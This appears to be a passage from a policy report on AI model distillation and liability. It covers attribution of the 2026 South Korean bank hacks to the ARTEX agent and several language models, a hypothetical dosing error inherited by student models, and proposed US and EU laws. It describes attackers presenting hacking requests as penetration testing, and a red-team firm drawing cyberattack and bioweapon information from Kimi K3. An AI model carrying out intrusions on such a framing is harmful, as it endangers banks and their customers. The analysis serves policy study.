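Between late September and early October 2026, attackers broke into several South Korean banks and other lenders. Smalley (2026) reports in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* that the breaches exposed the data of at least 68,000 people. The security firm CrowdStrike published its findings in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026).

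The attacker's main tool was ARTEX, an open-source program developed in China for penetration testing, which normally means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026) explains that ARTEX connects to outside language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek and is not one itself, so the tool's name doesn't identify which model was used.

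In this case, the attacker's own files showed some of the models used. Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, reports that CrowdStrike found ARTEX configuration files and AI session histories in open directories on the attacker's servers. ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash. The attacker also used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code. An investigator who saw only the words "Claude Code" might have wrongly recorded Anthropic's model for those sessions. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) adds that it isn't clear which model ran the attacker's other Claude sessions.

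Even the version of DeepSeek that the attacker used is not certain. The configuration files show which model the attacker requested, but Bot Mutiny quotes CrowdStrike's view that the attacker "likely" reached DeepSeek through a reseller, and a reseller can pass requests to a different model. Anthropic says DeepSeek itself has done this.

The table applies the second and third steps of the procedure. CrowdStrike gave the confidence level in the first row, and the other confidence levels are rough estimates based on the kind of evidence.

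| Layer | What the published evidence supports | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A Chinese speaker, probably after money | Moderate |
| Application | ARTEX and Claude Code | High |
| Model behind ARTEX | Mainly DeepSeek v4.1-flash | Fairly high, but lower for the exact version |
| Models behind Claude Code | GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in some sessions | Fairly high |
| Base models | Not established | None |
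| Teacher models | Not established | None |

CrowdStrike found personal details in one session that it thought probably belonged to the attacker, but warned that the details could not definitively identify anyone, according to The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026).

The accounts cited here are not enough to fill in the last row of the table. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of distilling Claude. The foreword to the report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China calls the breaches "an early warning" and makes a general accusation that Chinese developers harvest American models' outputs. None of this shows that v4.1-flash learned from Claude, let alone that Claude's outputs gave it the abilities the attacker used. Musk's testimony doesn't establish a teacher for Grok 4.6 either.

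It isn't clear that any safeguard failed, either. Coker reports that the attacker's files included a Chinese-language prompt describing how the model should carry out penetration tests. Such requests can look like authorised security work, which many models are meant to help with. An investigator could replay the saved prompts on v4.1-flash and other models to see which refuse. They would probably need DeepSeek's training records to find out whether a teacher model made any difference.

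The sources also differ on the number of incidents. Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, counts at least five affected lenders. Stanciuc (2026), in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*, reports that the police investigation covers seven firms and that Reuters counts at least nine targeted banks. CrowdStrike used a single internet address to link the attacks it studied. But the police told reporters that an address isn't proof of an attacker's location, and that most of the 28 addresses they had found were used to hide the attacker's tracks.

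On October 14, South Korea's financial regulator was still checking whether the same attacker was behind the incidents. By November 1, the evidence did not support blaming all of October's attacks on one attacker or one AI tool, according to 오 (2026), in *[해킹 도미노] ② 10월 해킹 대란이 남긴 질문…왜 잇따라 뚫렸나*, a report by the Yonhap news agency. The report also found that 130 of 555 South Korean financial firms had security shortcomings, so the record should cover the banks' own defences too. The safest course is to make one entry for each breached institution and link the entries that the evidence connects.

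Later incidents may need the same treatment. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a separate campaign that used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. The shared tool and model are a reason to link that campaign's entry to the South Korean ones, but not to merge them. ARTEX's developer has stopped releasing it, but Bot Mutiny reports that English and Korean derivatives remain available. The name ARTEX may never appear in attacks that use these derivatives.

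### Blaming the teacher because of a resemblance

Listing Anthropic as the teacher in the South Korean case would be a mistake because nobody has published evidence for it. The same mistake is easier to make when the two models behave alike. Suppose Birch's student writes "once a day" in 30% of its drafts for the clinic's request, and Alder's model does so in 28%, often in nearly the same words. That similarity alone isn't enough to name Alder as the source. If the control student has an error rate of 27%, the excess share is only 10%, and most of the fault probably came from web text that both companies used.

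Blaming Alder would be unfair and would leave the problem unsolved. Birch might delete Alder's answers, announce that it had fixed the student, and keep selling a model that is wrong in 27% of these drafts.

Birch stands to benefit from this mistake, as do Alder's competitors. A wrong entry can also spread, since journalists and people who maintain other databases copy from public records. If the investigator can't run a control, the entry should list Alder as a suspected teacher, give similar answers as the only evidence, and mark confidence as low.

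### Recording one inherited fault as many incidents

The opposite mistake is to treat every student model's error as a separate problem. Suppose 12 companies have trained students on outputs from the faulty version of Alder's model, and each student causes three overdoses a year. A regulator opens an investigation when it has ten similar reports about one developer. None of the 12 companies would reach ten reports in the first three years, by which time over 100 patients would have been hurt. If the regulator could sort the reports by teacher model, it would have ten about Alder's model within four months.

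If the companies investigated separately, each would also have to find and fix the wrong answers itself, while a single notice from Alder could help all 12. Car regulators dealt with a similar problem when airbag inflators made by Takata began to explode. The fault affected vehicles from 19 carmakers, and regulators could coordinate the recalls because they knew who had supplied the part.

A shared fault can also defeat the common precaution of having one model check another. Suppose the clinic has a second company's model check Birch's drafts, and each model gets the schedule wrong 1% of the time. Both models will be wrong in one case in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but could be wrong in as many as one in 100 if the second model is another of Alder's students and has the same fault. The clinic can't tell which case applies unless someone has recorded the lineage of both models.

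It is better to give each overdose its own entry than to merge them all into one, because some of the 12 companies may have picked up the error elsewhere. Each overdose entry records the patient, deployer and student developer. It also links to a separate entry on the suspected fault in Alder's model, with a stated confidence in the link. If a control student later shows that one company's model learned the error from the web, the investigator can remove that company's links and leave the others in place.

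## Proposed rules for assigning responsibility

The patient's claims against Alder depend on analogies with factory presses, generic drugs and stolen cars. A statute could replace those analogies with a definite rule. American lawmakers are discussing several liability bills, but none is known to mention distillation, so Alder's liability under them would depend on their general definitions. Other measures deal with distillation directly, but they only punish the copying and give no claim to people injured by the copy.

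### The AI LEAD Act

The most detailed proposal is the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley that would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. It would treat every AI system as a product, so Birch could no longer argue that it only sells a service.

Under the bill, a developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, which includes Birch. "Design" includes the choice of training data, so Birch would be responsible for choosing Alder's 400,000 exchanges. The term also covers unexpected behaviour, so Birch couldn't defend itself by saying that nobody meant the student to write "once a day". If a defect made the student unreasonably dangerous, Birch would be strictly liable however careful it had been.

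The bill doesn't mention companies that supply outputs, but the patient could try to hold Alder liable under it in two ways. The patient could argue that Alder helped design the student, which should work if Alder's engineers chose the dose questions and wrote the training script, but not if Alder only sold text. The patient could also argue that Alder's own model is the defective product. Alder is certainly that model's developer, and the bill covers foreseeable misuse as well as proper use. After the security agencies' advisory of September 2026, Alder could hardly call distillation unforeseeable. The patient would still have to prove that the defect in Alder's model was a close enough cause of the overdose, which is much the same problem as under existing law.

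If Birch is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the bill lets the patient collect from the deployer. The clinic could then owe the whole $1 million, even if a jury thought it only half as responsible as Alder. The clinic could ask Birch for repayment, but Birch has no money. The deployer is a strange substitute, since a clinic is usually much poorer than a teacher developer and knows less about the model. But the rule would give clinics a strong reason to ask for proof of insurance before using a small company's product.

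Two other provisions would affect student models. A foreign developer would have to appoint an agent in the United States to accept court papers before offering a model there. This would make the developer easier to sue, but it would not make it easier to collect damages. The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability for harm. Birch is itself a deployer of Alder's model, so the clause limiting its claim against Alder to $8,000 might not be enforceable.

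PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as introduced, with new co-sponsors in March 2026. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses.

### Proposals from autumn 2026

In late September 2026, Hawley turned his attention to hacking by AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he wanted AI companies to be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that he and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced a bill by October 1.

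*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill from US senators that would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to adopt reasonable safeguards. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking.

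A wrong dose isn't hacking, so this bill wouldn't help the patient. It would matter if Birch's student, running as an agent, broke into the clinic's computers. Birch might say it had trained the student for medicine and had no reason to test its hacking skills. Anthropic's experiments weaken that excuse, because distilled models gained cyber capabilities from exchanges with little cyber content. Alder didn't develop the agent, and none of the provisions 葉 describes covers a company that only supplied training data.

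Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told the senators that anti-hacking laws can fail against AI because the laws require proof of intent. He urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. Most of the subcommittee's Republicans were more concerned with staying ahead of China, so the bill's prospects are doubtful.

Two further drafts are less developed. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would help third parties bring claims against the companies that develop AI (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If that duty doesn't extend to people hurt by another company's model, and the override also displaces state injury law, the patient could end up with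 fewer claims than today.

*Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026) describes the bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October as limiting government action against advanced models to imminent, catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026) gives the threshold as more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a single overdose falls far below that. The bill's reported provisions concern the government's powers, not compensation or the supply of outputs. It is unclear how the draft defines a developer. The bill is still a company's proposal, and Anthropic has said it will revise it.

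### The withdrawn EU directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but the directive would have made causation easier to prove. Its disclosure rules would have covered providers and users of high-risk AI systems, as the AI Act defines those terms. Its presumption of causation could have applied more broadly, to any defendant whose fault had probably influenced an AI system's output.

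That wording might have covered Alder without treating it as the student's developer. Suppose the patient proved that Alder had carelessly sold Birch the file with the 40 wrong answers. If those answers were reasonably likely to have influenced the clinic's draft, a court could have presumed that they did. Alder would then have had to rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that a control student made the same mistake. For a student that wasn't a high-risk system, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought causation excessively difficult to prove.

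The patient would first have had to show that Alder broke a duty of care meant to prevent this kind of injury. That would be hard if Alder sold the answers, and harder if a reseller took them. The withdrawal still left a gap, because the similar presumptions in the revised Product Liability Directive help claimants against manufacturers, and a company that supplies only information may not count as one.

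### Measures against copying

The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy released NSTM-4, a memorandum on distillation, on April 23, 2026, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Under the memorandum, federal departments are to share intelligence about foreign distillation with American developers, help those developers strengthen their defences and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The Next Web notes that it is a policy statement, not a binding regulation. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in July a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3.

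Congress has a bill with penalties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to train or improve another model. The extraction must also involve one of the following:

- getting round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- using fraudulent or unauthorised credentials
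- breaking terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to train another model.

Suppose Alder is American and Birch is Dutch. Birch would be an "entity of concern" because it used the reseller's false accounts, even though the Netherlands isn't a country of concern under the bill. The State Department could name Birch on a public list for up to five years. Officials would consider adding it to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to it. The President could also freeze its property in the United States. If Birch were an American company, the bill wouldn't apply to it.

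The bill does not require anyone to test the student model or warn the clinics that use it, and it gives the patient no right to sue and no share of any penalty. An asset freeze could leave the patient worse off, because creditors generally need a government licence to collect from frozen property. The bill has exceptions for food, medicine and humanitarian aid, but none for people with a court judgment.

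The government's findings might at least help the patient prove that Birch trained on Alder's outputs. But the bill forbids the State Department from publishing a model owner's confidential information in the list without permission. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports criticism that a company could be listed on too little evidence, and a proposal for a public summary of the evidence behind each accusation. Such a summary would protect accused companies and give injured people something to use in court.

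Critics also object to basing federal sanctions on terms of service, which each company writes for itself and can change at will. According to 何, these critics would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) supports the bill's aim but wants changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research.

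The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The bill had not become law by November 15, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged Congress to pass it, arguing that it would allow more time to develop American models safely.

A third measure, the AI Cyber Defense Act of October 2026, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks. The standards would address attacks by entities from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing between developers.

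This bill gives injured people no claim either, but it could help them indirectly. Courts often treat industry standards as evidence of reasonable care. If NIST recommended that developers close accounts that show certain signs of bulk collection, and Alder ignored those signs, the patient could use the standard to argue that Alder had been careless.

### Whether ownership should bring responsibility

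The Model Theft Act defines an owner to include any American company with enough rights to "authorize or restrict" extraction from a closed model. If Alder can decide who may train models on its outputs, then perhaps it should also pay for the harm the resulting models cause. This argument has some force because businesses usually bear the costs of what they profit from, and Alder would look inconsistent if it told Congress that Birch's student was a copy of its model and then told a jury that it had nothing to do with the student.

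But a right to exclude people does not give the holder control over what they do. The owner of a stolen car can demand it back but usually doesn't pay for the thief's accidents. A patent holder can sue a company that copies its invention and normally owes nothing to people injured by the copy. If Alder's right to forbid distillation made it liable, Birch would make Alder owe damages by violating that right.

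Alder also has weaker rights than an ordinary owner, because developers rely mainly on contracts to prevent distillation. LawAI, a legal research group, questions the common assumption that distillation is theft.

The argument would also make far too many people liable. Johnson notes that media organisations and artists are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission. They too claim a right to decide who may train on what they made, but it would be absurd to hold a newspaper liable for the patient's overdose because Alder trained on its articles.

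Ownership is a better reason for liability when the owner has real control. If Alder licenses its answers and keeps the right to approve every release of the student model, it can refuse to approve a version that hasn't passed a dosing test. US law treats trademark licensors similarly. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, they are liable for a licensee's defective product if they substantially participated in designing, making or distributing it. Licensing a name isn't enough, so Meta's requirement that a student model's name begin with "Llama" wouldn't by itself make Meta liable.

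Alder's rights might also justify paying the patient before Alder when Birch goes bankrupt. Suppose Birch has $2 million left and owes $1 million to the patient and $2 million to Alder for breach of contract. Ordinary creditors share in proportion to their claims, so the patient would get about $667,000 and Alder about $1.33 million. If the patient were paid first, each would get $1 million. This rule would keep Alder from profiting from the student model before the person it harmed was paid, without making Alder liable for harm that Birch couldn't pay for.

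### Four possible rules

A legislature that wanted to settle the matter could choose among at least four rules:

1. Only the student developer is liable.
2. Both developers are jointly liable whenever the teacher's outputs caused the harm.
3. The student developer is liable, and the teacher developer joins it only if it licensed the outputs or knew of the fault.
4. The student developer is strictly liable and must carry insurance.

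The table compares what the patient would recover on average from a $1 million loss. It assumes that the patient can prove the case against Birch, and that Birch has a 50% chance of being able to pay in full and otherwise pays nothing. The chance of proving that Alder's outputs caused the error is 76%, the product of the investigator's earlier estimates of 95% for training on those outputs and 80% for causation. Under the fourth rule, the policy is large enough to cover the claim.

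| Rule | Alder licensed the outputs | Birch took them and Alder knew of no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Student developer alone | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Both developers jointly | $880,000 | $880,000 |
| Teacher developer only with a licence or knowledge | $880,000 | $500,000 |
| Strict liability with insurance | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

#### Cost of proof

The patient doesn't have to trace anything to Alder under the first and fourth rules. Under the other two, tracing is worthwhile for a large injury when Birch can't pay, since a 76% chance of $1 million easily justifies spending $21,000 on control students. For a $30,000 injury, the same chance is worth $22,800, which barely covers the tests and leaves little for a lawyer. Joint liability would therefore do little for people with smaller losses unless many of them shared the evidence.

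After paying the patient, an insurer could usually take over the patient's claim against Alder. It could also spread the cost of control students over several claims more easily than a patient could. If Birch's student causes three similar overdoses a year, one set of control students costs the insurer $7,000 per claim. The insurer and Alder would then dispute the lineage, and the patient wouldn't have to wait for the result.

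#### Incentives to prevent harm

Making Birch solely liable works well if it can pay and deals openly with Alder. Birch could offer more for answers that a pharmacist had checked, or demand a guarantee. Suppose Alder sells the same 6,000 dose answers to 12 companies. A single $20,000 review by Alder would replace 12 separate reviews by the buyers, so they have good reason to pay Alder to do it. If the buyers are short of money and don't expect to pay for injuries, they may not fund the review. Joint liability, or liability for licensed outputs, gives Alder its own reason to do it.

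The case for making Alder jointly liable is much weaker when Birch took the outputs. Alder can't warn a company it doesn't know about, and it already has commercial reasons to prevent copying. Liability would probably add little to those reasons, and it would make Alder pay for mistakes that Birch could have found with a few hundred test drafts.

Insurance helps most with large accidents. Strict liability alone gives Birch no reason to choose a cautious release over a cheap one if an accident with either would bankrupt it. With full insurance, a 1% chance of causing $100 million in injuries would add about $1 million to the premium for the cautious release, while a 1% chance of causing $500 million would add about $5 million for the cheap one. Birch would therefore save about $4 million in premiums by choosing the cautious release. This works only if the insurer can tell the two releases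 apart and the policy limit is high enough. If the law required only $100 million of cover, the expected payout would be $1 million for either release, and the incentive would disappear.

Insurers might also refuse to cover student models, or charge more than small developers can afford. Faults that spread through distillation are especially hard to insure because one fault can lead to many related claims. An insurer that covered 12 students with the same dosing error, each causing three overdoses a year, would face 36 claims a year. It would therefore want to know each model's lineage before setting a price, which gives developers a reason to keep the records that investigators need. The law should make the insurer pay the patient even if Birch lied about those records, and then let the insurer recover the money from Birch.

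### Effects on open models

Joint liability would be hardest on developers that publish their models and let anyone distil them. Suppose a free teacher model has 10,000 students, and each student has a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing a $1 million injury through a fault inherited from the teacher. The expected loss is $10 million a year, and the teacher's developer earns nothing from the students. The developer would probably stop publishing, or forbid distillation in its licence without trying to enforce the ban. The third rule creates the same problem if a public licence counts as permission. Limiting that rule to negotiated licences would avoid most of the problem, because a developer that negotiates can ask how the student will be used.

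The AI LEAD Act makes no exception for free or open-source models, so a university that gave away a defective student model could be strictly liable. The EU's exemption for non-commercial open-source software seems better suited to compulsory insurance, because it leaves liability with the company that sells the finished product. A company that supplies a clinic can buy a policy, but someone who uploads model weights from home probably can't.

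A complete exemption for open models would go too far. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they improve defence and transparency. 葉 reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts this. The British security company Mindgard got Kimi K3 to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. A developer can't recall weights once others have downloaded them, so it seems reasonable to expect even a developer that charges nothing to test for dangerous capabilities before release.

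The Model Theft Act could favour open models by accident. It protects only closed ones, so a developer in Birch's position could avoid sanctions by distilling DeepSeek's R1, whose licence allows it. The patient would be no safer, since R1 might make the same mistake about methotrexate.

### Willingness to disclose faults

Joint liability would also discourage teacher developers from reporting that others had copied their models. Anthropic risked little in court when it announced that Alibaba had generated over 151 million exchanges with Claude. If teacher developers were liable for harm caused by student models, anyone injured by an Alibaba model could use that announcement as evidence against Anthropic. Teacher developers would then have good reason not to disclose unauthorised distillation, and most public information about it comes from their reports.

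Liability based on knowledge has a similar flaw, because Alder could avoid it by not looking for faults. One remedy is to make Alder liable for keeping a known fault secret and protect it once it publishes a warning. Suppose Alder discovers the methotrexate error in March and has 30 days to publish the affected versions and dates. If it does so, it isn't liable for later overdoses involving students it doesn't control, but it is liable if it stays silent and the patient is hurt in June.

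That protection still gives Alder no reason to look for faults. The rule could also cover faults in licensed outputs that reasonable testing would have found. Alder would then have to test the 6,000 dose answers before selling them to a maker of medical software, but not for every use that an unknown copier might make of them.
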